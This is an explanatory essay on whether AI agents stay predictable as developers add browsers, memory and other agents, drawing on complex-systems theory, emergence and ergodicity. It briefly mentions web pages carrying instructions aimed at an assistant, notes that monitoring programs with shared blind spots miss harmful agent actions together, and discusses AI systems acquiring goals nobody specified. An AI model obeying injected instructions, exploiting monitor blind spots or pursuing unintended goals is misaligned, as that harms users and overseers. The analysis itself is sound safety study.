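# Can the behaviour of advanced AI systems be predicted when new components are added?

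## What is being predicted, and what counts as a new component

An AI system sold in 2026 is usually an assembly of parts. At its centre is a model, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text and other data. They connect the model to other components, such as a web browser, a store of notes that serves as memory, or other models. A model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing, is an agent. Developers keep adding components to agents, often after testing and releasing them. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, disagree about whether anyone can predict how the enlarged system will behave. Much of the dispute is older than AI and concerns what one can infer about a whole from its parts.

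### Complicated and complex

A thermostat's behaviour is easy to predict. It compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heater on or off. Its parts stay the same, an engineer can write down the equation for how the room warms, and test results remain valid unless someone changes the wiring. A bridge is much larger, but its behaviour is predictable for similar reasons.

Having many parts does not by itself make a system unpredictable. In *Engineering complex systems*, Ottino's example of a complicated system is the most elaborate mechanical watches, which have about a thousand parts. Each part can be understood in isolation, and the whole can be put back together from the parts. In a complex system, such as an ecosystem or the US power grid, studying the pieces may give no clue to what the whole will do. Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Engineering Complex Systems*, draw the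 same distinction using a trip to Mars. Getting people there involves very complicated problems, such as radiation and the landing, but engineers can solve each one separately and then combine the solutions. A colony that produces its own food and oxygen needs an ecosystem, which exists only as a whole. Amaral and Lee illustrate the difficulty with Biosphere 2, a $150 million glass dome in which eight people sealed themselves from 1991 to 1993. Crops yielded little, the oxygen supply fell by a quarter and the experiment failed, for reasons still unknown when Amaral and Lee wrote. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish "complicated" from "complex", as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) complain in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

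An AI agent's model, taken alone, is closer to the watch. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, and Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, class neural networks, even one with 175 billion parameters, as what they call logic systems, alongside steam engines and motor vehicles. They think nobody can model the world around the network, including its people. The comparison with a watch fits less well once the model runs in a loop with tools, memory and other agents. The model's output goes to a tool, the tool's result becomes the model's next input, and a note saved today can affect a decision next week. The set of parts also changes. Researchers disagree about whether all this makes the agent complex or only very complicated.

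### Emergence

Emergence is the usual term for what one misses by studying parts separately, and the usual starting point is *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but he denied that one can therefore rebuild the world from those laws.

He compared a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through to the other side, inverting the pyramid some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, heavier still, should invert in theory, but nobody has observed it doing so at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, made by a living thing, the idea of inversion no longer makes sense, because the molecule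 is a spiral that always turns the same way. The same laws govern all these molecules, yet a chemist who generalised from ammonia would be wrong about sugar. Knowing the laws is also not enough to explain what follows from them. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before anyone explained it.

Anderson left open how hard the step from parts to whole must be before it counts as emergence. The philosopher Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed a definition for systems in which a rule *D* governs how the states of the small parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property *P* of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive *P* from *D* and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying *D* repeatedly and observing the result. Even an ideal calculator would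 have to go through the same steps, though it would do so faster.

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are the whole of *D*. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads outward and leaves debris. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau admits that he has no proof that a short cut is impossible; the evidence is that nobody has one.

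Weak emergence, then, does not make a property unpredictable in principle, and Bedau disagrees here with older philosophers who defined emergence by unpredictability. But prediction requires knowing the outside conditions. If things enter and leave a system, those conditions include everything that will enter while it runs, and Bedau grants that we can know this only "in principle". For example, a developer can run a copy of an AI agent but cannot test it on next month's internet in advance.

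### Absent, abrupt or surprising

In writing on AI the word emergence covers several different things, and an argument that starts with one of them often ends with another.

A system can have a property that its parts lack. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) gives the example of a building, which provides shelter although a single brick does not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) points out that a trained network can recognise a cat although no single neuron can. Emergence of this sort is very common, and it implies nothing about whether the property can be forecast. A builder, for example, knows before starting work that the building will provide shelter.

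An ability may also arrive abruptly as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give a standard example from older models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. How abrupt this is depends partly on the scoring. If we assume, for simplicity, that every answer has three digits and that a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of *p* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That looks much more like steady improvement, given that the largest model is over thirteen times the size of the middle one. A follow-up study that Krakauer and colleagues cite found that some of the jumps smooth out under more continuous measures, though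 other researchers doubt that this holds generally. Even an abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

Surprise depends on the observer, so the same ability may surprise the public but not the engineers who had watched it improve for months. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau leaves surprise out of his classification of emergence, which covers only the objective kinds.

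Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper brought the word "emergence" into research on language models, defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that one "thus" cannot predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. The addition example shows that this inference from abruptness to unpredictability is weak, since a forecaster who scored digits instead of whole sums might have had a trend to extrapolate. Krakauer and colleagues would keep the word for cases where a whole has a new and shorter description of its own, which would make emergence a help to forecasters. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, amends Bedau's definition in the same direction. The safest usage is the broad one, in which emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts do not have singly, whether or not anyone can predict them.

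### An assistant that grows

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) use the idea of a phase space to distinguish adding something new to a system from adding more of the same. Describing a system requires state variables, quantities that describe how its elements are behaving, and each type of element has its own. The phase space has one dimension for every distinct variable. On this definition, adding more elements of an existing type leaves the space unchanged, but adding a new type can add dimensions that equations written for the old space do not include. Simon's (2023) review of Landgrebe and Smith's book on the subject lists the seven features the book uses to identify complex systems, the first of which includes changes in the types of element.

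An assistant that only answers questions carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a description of one use needs only the question, the reply and a few settings. If the company runs ten thousand copies to serve more customers, it has ten thousand times as much to record, but the records are of the same kind.

Then the company gives the assistant a browser. The model now receives text written by strangers, and it can click links and make purchases as well as write sentences. No matter how many questions testers had asked the old assistant, they would have no record of what it does when a web page contains instructions addressed to it, because it could not open web pages.

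The next component is a memory. An assistant's behaviour can now depend on past events and their order, so two assistants with the same model can give different replies to the same question. A false note saved on Monday can lead to a bad decision on Friday.

Last, the company connects the assistant to other agents, and the assistant gives them tasks and uses their results. Some of what it reads is now the result of other agents working on what it wrote earlier. Even if these agents are copies of the same model, they add something new because they exchange messages, which the ten thousand copies serving separate customers never did. The type of an element therefore depends on what it does in the system, so one can't identify it by inspecting the element alone.

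Whether a new component adds a new variable depends on what is being described. Web pages, notes and messages from colleagues all reach the model as text, which it has always taken as input, so a description of the model alone has no new variable, only unfamiliar values of an old one. A description of the whole system, including its purchases and stored notes, does have new variables. Both descriptions are correct, and some of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

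Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call an outcome unpredictable if one cannot tell which of the possibilities will occur, and "unprestatable" if one cannot even foresee how the range of possibilities will evolve, as with the evolution of living things. They judge current AI systems to be somewhat unpredictable but not unprestatable. This seems right for the company's own additions to the assistant with a browser, since the company chose the browser and can list what it permits. It is less clear whether it holds for what strangers may put on the other end of the connection.

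### Able to, how often, and this time

"Predicting what an AI system will do" can mean predicting what it is able to do, how often it does something across many uses, or what it will do in one given case. The Game of Life shows how much these differ. Conway proved that Life is able to run any algorithm, because its patterns can be arranged into a computer. How often something happens in Life can be measured. For example, anyone who tries enough random starting positions can estimate the probability *k* that a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, soon appears; Bedau reports that one usually does. Often the only way to find out what a given starting pattern will do is to run it, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle.

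For the assistant with a browser, the corresponding questions are whether it can book a flight at all, in what share of bookings it picks the wrong date, and whether it will pick the wrong date for this customer tonight. One success shows that it can book a flight, while repeated failures may only mean that nobody asked in the right way. Estimating how often it errs takes many trials that resemble real use, and even these can miss rare errors. If 1,000 independent trials produce no error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but at a million bookings a day that could still mean almost 3,000 errors daily. Tonight's result is even harder to predict. In theory, a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, but Havlík notes that developers deliberately add randomness when the model picks its words, and that tiny rounding differences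 in the hardware can add more.

Simon makes a similar distinction about hurricanes. Perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but meteorologists can model how hurricanes in general behave. People who overlook this difference end up arguing about different claims. For example, Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2021 that a conversation program trained on recorded dialogues would fail, if not in the next conversation then in one soon after. A success rate of 99% does not refute that claim, because the program still fails in some conversations.

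A measured frequency, though, describes only the system on which it was measured. Bedau also ran Life with slightly different rules. If a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, instead of two or three, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few still or blinking remnants. If exactly two neighbours are needed for both birth and survival, almost every pattern spreads chaotically without end. Each variant is statistically easy to predict after a little experimenting, but the value of *k* from the original game would have misled anyone who applied it to either one. Similarly, any measurement of the assistant from before it had a browser may no longer hold, and there are four main views of what to do about this. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can adequately model systems whose kinds of element keep changing, so past data give no guarantee about what comes next.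 The AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* treats AI systems as complex adaptive systems, in which new behaviour can appear as they grow, so ordinary engineering cannot show that a large system is safe because a small one is. A third view, supported by Krakauer and colleagues' account of emergence, is that behaviour is regular in the aggregate even where single acts are not, and that these regularities can be measured and used. The fourth is that developers must make systems predictable by restricting what they can do and proving that they stay within the restrictions.

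## The argument that systems with changing kinds of element cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025; first edition 2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no machine will ever equal human intelligence. Roughly, they argue that engineers can build a machine only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what it will do. In their view, the human brain and the world it has to cope with are complex systems, and no mathematics can model such systems well enough, so nobody can build a machine that does what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith were not trying to show that nobody can forecast AI, but their claim about what mathematics can model matters for forecasting. If it holds for brains and the weather, it might also hold for an AI agent whose components keep changing.

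Whether a system can be modelled "well enough" depends on the model's purpose. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's definition, under which a model is adequate if it can be used to build something that meets a given set of requirements. The model may deviate from reality in ways that don't affect whether those requirements are met. For example, a weather forecast may be adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow but useless for choosing the date of an outdoor wedding next summer.

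### Seven features of a complex system

Simon summarises the book's list of seven features of complex systems, the first of which is change. Elements enter and leave the system, its boundary shifts, and often the kinds of element and the ways they interact change too. A new kind of element can therefore enlarge the phase space beyond what the old equations cover.

A comparison with astronomy shows why systems are so much harder to model when their kinds of element change. The paths of three stars that orbit one another are hard to predict, because no known formula gives them in general and small errors in the starting positions can grow. But the stars remain three stars, so the phase space stays the same, and good approximations are often available. As Simon points out, NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. It also deflected another asteroid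 by crashing a probe into it. But NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead. The weather is an open system, which things keep entering and leaving, and this can make modelling even harder.

Saba (2022), in his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers train on data from today's roads. Once there are many such cars, their collective behaviour may change the rules by which everyone drives, and the training data would then no longer describe traffic accurately.

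The other six features need less explanation:

- Elements interact according to their kind. When a cell attaches a phosphate group to a protein, the protein, the enzyme and the molecule that supplies the phosphate all have different roles. In Newton's mechanics, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to describe every interaction.
- All four fundamental forces of physics act together, which Landgrebe and Smith call force overlay.
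- The system is non-ergodic, which means that averages can mislead about a single history.
- A source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- The system is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

It is unclear how many of these features a system must have. Simon reserves the term "fully complex" for systems with all seven, while Landgrebe and Smith have written that one is enough. One seems too few, since all four forces also act in a wristwatch. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith list six features. They drop chaos, list the lack of a stable phase space separately, and move non-ergodicity out of the list to make it the formal core of the argument. Dropping chaos seems right, given what NASA can do despite it.

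### When the average misleads

To define ergodicity, take a system whose state *x* moves to a new state *T*(*x*) at each step, under a rule that preserves probabilities. A set of states is invariant if the system never crosses its border in either direction. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, so that the space does not split into separate regions that trap whatever starts in them. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows from this. For any reasonable measurement *f*, and almost any starting point, the average along one long run approaches the average over all possible states:

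(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*Tⁿ*⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*]

In such a system, watching one case for long enough is as good as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, but this stops being true if the bottle is heated or shaken.

Their second example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets all their wealth on a coin toss in each round. Heads multiplies that wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the game appears to pay 5% a round.

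Suppose many players start with $100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, as 5% growth per round implies, but three in four players have lost money. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is roughly $13,150 per player, with nearly all of that average coming from a few extremely lucky players. The median player has about 52 cents, and about 86% of players have less than they started with.

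The gamble shows why it is a mistake to infer an individual's prospects from a population average. It is a poor example of something that nobody can model, since a one-line model produces all the numbers above. It even has an ergodic quantity. A win adds 0.405 to the natural logarithm of a player's wealth and a loss subtracts 0.511, so over a long enough game every player's logarithm falls by about 0.053 a round, which is also the average across players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because those lack recurrent patterns. If so, the difficulty of modelling real systems must come from the missing patterns, not from the difference between the two kinds of average.

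### From past data to future error

The application to AI goes through the way developers train a model. They adjust the model *f* until its average error on *n* examples is low:

R̂ = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output for the input *xᵢ* is from the right answer *yᵢ*. Developers want to know the expected error R on the cases that will arise in use. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, which people usually assume when they forecast from tests. Landgrebe and Smith write D₀ for the distribution in training and D₁ for the one in use, and state the problem as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀. This treats the distributions as sets of cases, and it means that use includes something that training did not. A low error in training and testing then gives "no guarantee as to future performance". They hold that this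 is always so for human beings and their environment.

The conclusion about guarantees is right, but we can say more exactly how much of the guarantee is lost. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of its answers wrong in tests, and the company then adds a browser. A fifth of the assistant's work now involves web pages of a kind nobody tested, and it does the other four fifths as before. If it handles every web page correctly, its error rate will be 0.8%, and if it gets every one wrong, 20.8%. The old test still limits how high the error rate can be, provided the company knows what share of the work is new and that the browser has not affected the rest. If the company knows neither, the old test no longer guarantees anything.

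Ergodicity contributes less to this than the 2026 paper suggests. For example, a bag might hold two bent coins, one of which lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone draws one and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, since the share of heads in any one run tends to 70% or 30% and never to the overall average of 50%. But the process doesn't change, so a few hundred tosses are enough to estimate how often the coin will land heads. A company that adds a browser, however, changes the distribution immediately, whether or not the process was ergodic before. The change in the kinds of case undermines the forecast, so the argument depends again on the first feature on the book's list.

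A model may also work on new kinds of data without any guarantee that it will. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) wrote that a trained model would compute undesired outputs on data from a different distribution. They concluded that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, because conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough of them for training. Language models have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject, though their training data did not include those conversations. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe such models as partial models of a complex system, good at mostly correct syntax. This understates what the models do, and in the 2019 paper they did not suggest that a partial model could do so much.

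Landgrebe and Smith reply that test scores overstate the models' abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix real faults in public software. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the models had seen those solutions in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that was not public, leading models scored about 23% at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith grant that part of this gap exists because the new tasks are harder, and that a flawed test does not show that the models lack the ability.

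Newer results have made much of this out of date. The 23% figure is from 2025, and later models do far better on long programming tasks. AI systems have also proved mathematical theorems that had been open problems, and no training set can have contained those proofs. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith's expectation that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. The complaint that a fixed test cannot show how a model will do after conditions change is still correct, however good the models are.

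### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman arrived at a related view of novelty by thinking about what he calls the adjacent possible. This consists of whatever does not exist yet but is one step away from what does, such as the molecules that a single reaction could make out of those already present. Each new molecule can then take part in further reactions, so the adjacent possible grows as the system moves into it. Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, gives Kauffman's equation for the growth:

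*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + Σ *αⁱ* × C(*M*ₜ, *i*), summed over *i* from 1 to *M*ₜ

*M*ₜ is the number of elements at time *t*, and C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of them. The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, limits how many combinations lead to something new, especially among large combinations. The sum equals (1 + *α*) to the power *M*ₜ, minus 1, by the binomial theorem. With *α* at 0.1, ten elements produce 1.6 new ones in the next step, while a hundred produce almost 13,800. If the equation and the value of *α* are right, a forecaster can use them to calculate how many new elements to expect, but not what those elements will be.

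*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) applies this idea to the uses of objects. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or something to crack coconuts on. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't help anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts, because the two uses depend on different properties of the block. Nobody can therefore list all of an object's uses in advance.

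From this they infer that an algorithm can never find a really new use, because it works by deduction from the objects and properties that its programmers defined. A planning program could discover how to crack the coconut only if it already contained the facts that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare such a program to a world of LEGO bricks, which allows a huge number of combinations but only of the kinds the bricks permit, and say that living things also have sticky tape and a cutter.

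The two halves of this argument have opposite implications for forecasting. If nobody can list all the uses of a browser, testers cannot check them all before release. But if programs cannot find uses that are not on a list, AI should be easier to forecast than people, since it would never do anything the list leaves out. The second half fits the planning program much better than it fits a language model, which learns from a vast amount of text describing many improvised uses, rather than from a table of properties for engine blocks.

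Roli and colleagues also deny that AI programs are agents. They argue that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replies, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, that language models have plenty of such history, in the gigabytes of weights from their training and in the text of the current conversation. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, emphasises another difference more, that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals. This may well matter for whether AI is really intelligent, but it matters less for forecasting, because an agent can put a tool to an unforeseen use while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

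Marín treats language models as more like organisms. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so an early choice in a story restricts what can happen later. Marín takes this path dependence as proof that language models are non-ergodic, and he uses Kauffman's equation to describe how their abilities grow. In his version, the vocabulary stays fixed while the range of meanings the model can build from it expands, within limits set by the model's design, training data and context.

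The proof is not convincing. A model that looks back over a fixed number of words and gives every word in its vocabulary some chance of coming next can, if it runs without stopping, get from any stretch of text to any other. A standard result on random processes then makes it ergodic, however strongly each word depends on the ones before. In practice it would need far longer than the age of the universe to visit every possible text. Marín allows that a system can count as non-ergodic when it moves too slowly for the observer, and in that looser sense he is right. His link between Kauffman's equation and attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, is also loose, because it relies partly on both having coefficients between 0 and 1. But attention takes a weighted average of what is already there, while Kauffman's sum counts additions. Marín does not regard non-ergodic systems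 as hopeless, and he wants the framework to help developers guide which abilities appear.

### Where AI programs belong

As their comparison with steam engines suggests, Landgrebe and Smith class AI programs as logic systems, the predictable kind, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, add that such systems can at best partially emulate complex ones, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Their 2026 paper calls large language models perfectly computable. The book, in a passage that Simon quotes, adds that when a model of a complex system runs on a computer, it becomes a process of the computer, which is itself a logic system. In their account, the brain and the world resist modelling. On a strict reading, then, the argument gives no reason to doubt forecasts of an AI program in isolation, but strong reasons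 to doubt forecasts of its surroundings.

Being able to write down a system's equations helps less than it sounds, though, as the Game of Life shows. Simon cites it as a digital system that arguably has the seven features, if one looks for counterparts of energy and forces inside the simulation. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) replies similarly to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a mechanical system can never be complex because its specification contains all there is to know about it. Computer simulations are mechanical in this sense but still show emergence.

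Simon also finds several of the features in neural networks, especially during training. The network's parameters change, and so does the distribution of the data it samples. Training often gets stuck in a locally optimal solution, so the result depends on the starting point, and the average over all possible solutions is of little use for predicting one run. Near the border between two such solutions, a tiny difference can decide which one the network reaches. Even a trained network has different kinds of layers with different functions, and it responds to context.

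If Simon is right, the argument also counts against forecasting AI, because the training of a network would be among the systems that nobody can model. Landgrebe and Smith reject this, answering that a logic system can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being complex, and that engineers always design a machine with a constant phase space. This is plausible for a finished network with fixed weights, since a forecaster who has the weights can run it. Simon notes that without the exact weights, copying a network's behaviour precisely is also intractable, because one slightly stronger connection could change a few critical decisions.

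The answer is much less plausible for the whole agent. An assistant that gains a browser, then a memory, then colleagues does acquire new kinds of element. Its boundary also moves when it saves part of a web page as a note, because text from its surroundings becomes part of its memory. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably reply that people make these changes and that the machine does not evolve by itself. That helps a forecaster only if people announce what they are about to add, and only as far as they do. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a machine can change from a logic system into a complex one, and their example is a nuclear reactor that gets out of control.

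The argument counts against forecasting AI agents only if they stop being logic systems and become complex systems. But if they do, it is harder for its proponents to maintain that machines can never have the properties on which human intelligence depends.

Saba accepts that some machines may be impossible to model mathematically, but denies that this stops anyone from building them. His example is a program in the language LISP that rewrites itself as it runs. Such programs run on ordinary computers, but he holds that no one can model them mathematically because doing so would lead to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. Saba overstates his case, because the proof only rules out a method that works for every program, and many particular programs can still be analysed. But he is right to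 separate building from modelling. Landgrebe and Smith reassure readers that engineers cannot build what they cannot model. Without that premise, the rest of their argument leads to a more worrying conclusion, that companies can build and sell systems whose behaviour nobody can forecast.

### One hurricane and many

How much of this applies to AI depends on how firmly Landgrebe and Smith have shown that complex systems cannot be modelled. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that "cannot" might mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare it to the impossibility of solving the halting problem. But that impossibility has a proof, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Rapaport finds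 no such proof in their book, only a long survey of methods that do not work and the opinions of eminent physicists.

Smith, in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about physics. Saba, who finds most of the book convincing, similarly objects that "never" is a very long time. These replies show that the impossibility is unproved. They are little help to a company deciding this month whether to connect its assistant to other agents, because it can't use a method that nobody has developed yet, even if one is possible.

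The distinction between one hurricane and hurricanes in general is more useful in practice. Simon argues that even if nobody can model one person's brain well enough to predict their every choice, somebody might still be able to build a system that behaves as intelligent beings generally do. He compares this to a 1980s drum machine, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but which people still used to make good music.

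Peters's gamble shows that a forecaster who models only typical behaviour must still choose the right quantity. A company with a million copies of an assistant may care about the total cost of their errors, in which case it needs the average over all copies. A single customer who relies on the same assistant for years, with each mistake making the next one worse, needs the typical outcome over time, as does the player with 52 cents.

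Another reason hurricanes in general can be modelled is that next year's will consist of the same warm water and moving air as last year's, so the record of past storms applies to them. Landgrebe and Smith can use this against Simon. If a new ingredient entered the atmosphere, the record would describe a kind of storm that no longer formed. Similarly, once the company adds a memory to its assistant, the error rate recorded earlier describes the assistant without the memory.

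A forecast also does not have to be perfect to be useful. Rapaport responds to the book's remark that self-driving cars need a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. He replies that human drivers do not have it either, and that the sensible measure is whether the total number of serious accidents falls. He adds that even the best self-driving cars might have fewer accidents of the familiar kinds but also introduce kinds that human drivers never have. The total is easy to count once the cars are on the road. Before then, the records of human drivers can provide a rate for the familiar accidents, but they contain no cases of the new ones.

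## The argument that AI systems are complex adaptive systems beyond ordinary engineering

Landgrebe and Smith classify a trained network as a logic system and attribute the difficulty of prediction to the world around it. Some machine-learning researchers think the network is itself a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts interact and adjust to their surroundings, as are the company that trains it and the society that uses it. They think the usual methods for making a bridge or an engine safe are not enough, and that developers will discover some of the ways an AI system can fail only by trying it out, but they don't conclude that forecasting is hopeless.

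Hendrycks gives the fullest version of this argument in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He describes two ways to work out how a system behaves from its parts. With a bicycle, one can follow the mechanism from the pedals to the wheel. With a box of gas, nobody can follow 10²³ particles, but they move independently enough for averages to give the pressure and temperature. Neither method works for an ant colony, because the ants influence one another too much for averages to be reliable, but too loosely to be traced like the parts of a machine. A hundred army ants on the ground walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands together behave like a single intelligent animal.

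Hendrycks classes neural networks as complex systems, like ant colonies. In a large network, one feature of an image activates many neurons, and one neuron responds to many unrelated features, so researchers can rarely isolate a part and label it. They have identified what some parts do, but only with huge effort, and he thinks this has explained little of networks' higher-level behaviour.

### Loops

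The argument relies on two hallmarks of complex adaptive systems, emergence and feedback. In feedback, a system's output changes its surroundings, which then become its next input. Hendrycks gives the example of a program that ranks advertisements by how many clicks they get. People click more on whatever is at the top. If the program underestimates this effect, it treats the extra clicks as evidence of relevance and may keep the same advertisement on top indefinitely. If it overestimates the effect, the top advertisement always gets fewer clicks than expected, and the program keeps reshuffling the list. An engineer who checked only that the program counts clicks and sorts correctly would miss both problems.

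He also uses the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *x*ₙ × (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ₙ is the population in generation *n*, as a share of the maximum the environment can support, and *r* is the growth rate. A large population runs short of food and shrinks, and a small one recovers. Suppose two populations start at 40% and 41%. With *r* at 3.2, both soon alternate between about 51% and 80%, and after eight generations they are a tenth of a percentage point apart. With *r* at 3.8, one is at 63% after eight generations and the other at 19%. Someone who had studied the population only at 3.2 would correctly conclude that small errors in the first count don't matter there, but that conclusion would be badly wrong at 3.8.

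Training can be just as sensitive to its starting point, as Simon noted. Havlík cites experiments in which changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training could have the same effect as choosing all new starting weights, though the resulting networks may not differ much in how well they perform.

Feedback can also make a system easier to predict. At 3.2 it removes the effect of the starting point, and a thermostat is predictable because it works by feedback. So finding a feedback loop is not enough to show that a system is unpredictable, which also depends on how strong the loop is and whether it amplifies or damps changes.

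### Reliability, modularity and redundancy

Engineers typically guard against failure by making each part reliable, dividing the system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread, and adding backups. Defenders of the complex-systems view argue that emergence and feedback weaken all three safeguards.

A system can fail even when its parts are reliable. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in 1999, had thrusters to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to turn them off on landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered this as a landing, the software shut off the thrusters, and the lander crashed. As Hendrycks points out, every component did what its designers intended. This is debatable, because the connection between two parts is arguably a part too, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* notes, and here the connection was faulty. The crash does show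 that testing parts separately is not enough, but it is weak evidence that such failures are beyond ordinary engineering, since a realistic test of the whole landing sequence might have caught the mistake.

A system is modular only if the job of each part can be described separately. Five two-layer networks can't do the work of one ten-layer network, because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly and depends on what earlier layers did. Defenders of the view also argue that feedback makes modules less separate over time. They cite the US government, whose branches have formally separate powers but have adapted to one another and found ways around the limits on those powers.

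Redundancy works best if the backups fail independently. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 1% of an agent's harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both programs miss 0.01% of the actions. If half of each program's misses come from a shared blind spot, as might happen with two copies of one model, both miss about 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes a dependent failure in the space shuttle Challenger. The primary O-ring seal failed and led the backup to fail too, and confidence in the backup had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather.

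Backups can also cause accidents. According to *Normal Accidents* (Princeton University Press), tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

### Goals nobody specified

If studying a system's parts cannot reveal every failure, some failures will appear only in use. Hendrycks compares this to medicine, where researchers with a good theory of how a drug works still need clinical trials because nobody can predict every reaction in the body. His AI example is Tay, a chatbot that began making racist and sexist comments soon after its release on Twitter, presumably because it learned them from users. He advises developers to start with small systems that work and expand them cautiously.

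He also expects AI systems to acquire goals that nobody gave them. A system with a difficult goal divides it into subgoals, and a subgoal can displace the original goal. Company departments, for example, sometimes pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Training might also produce unintended goals, because it selects a network for good results and not for the reasons behind them. Many different goals could produce the same good results in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

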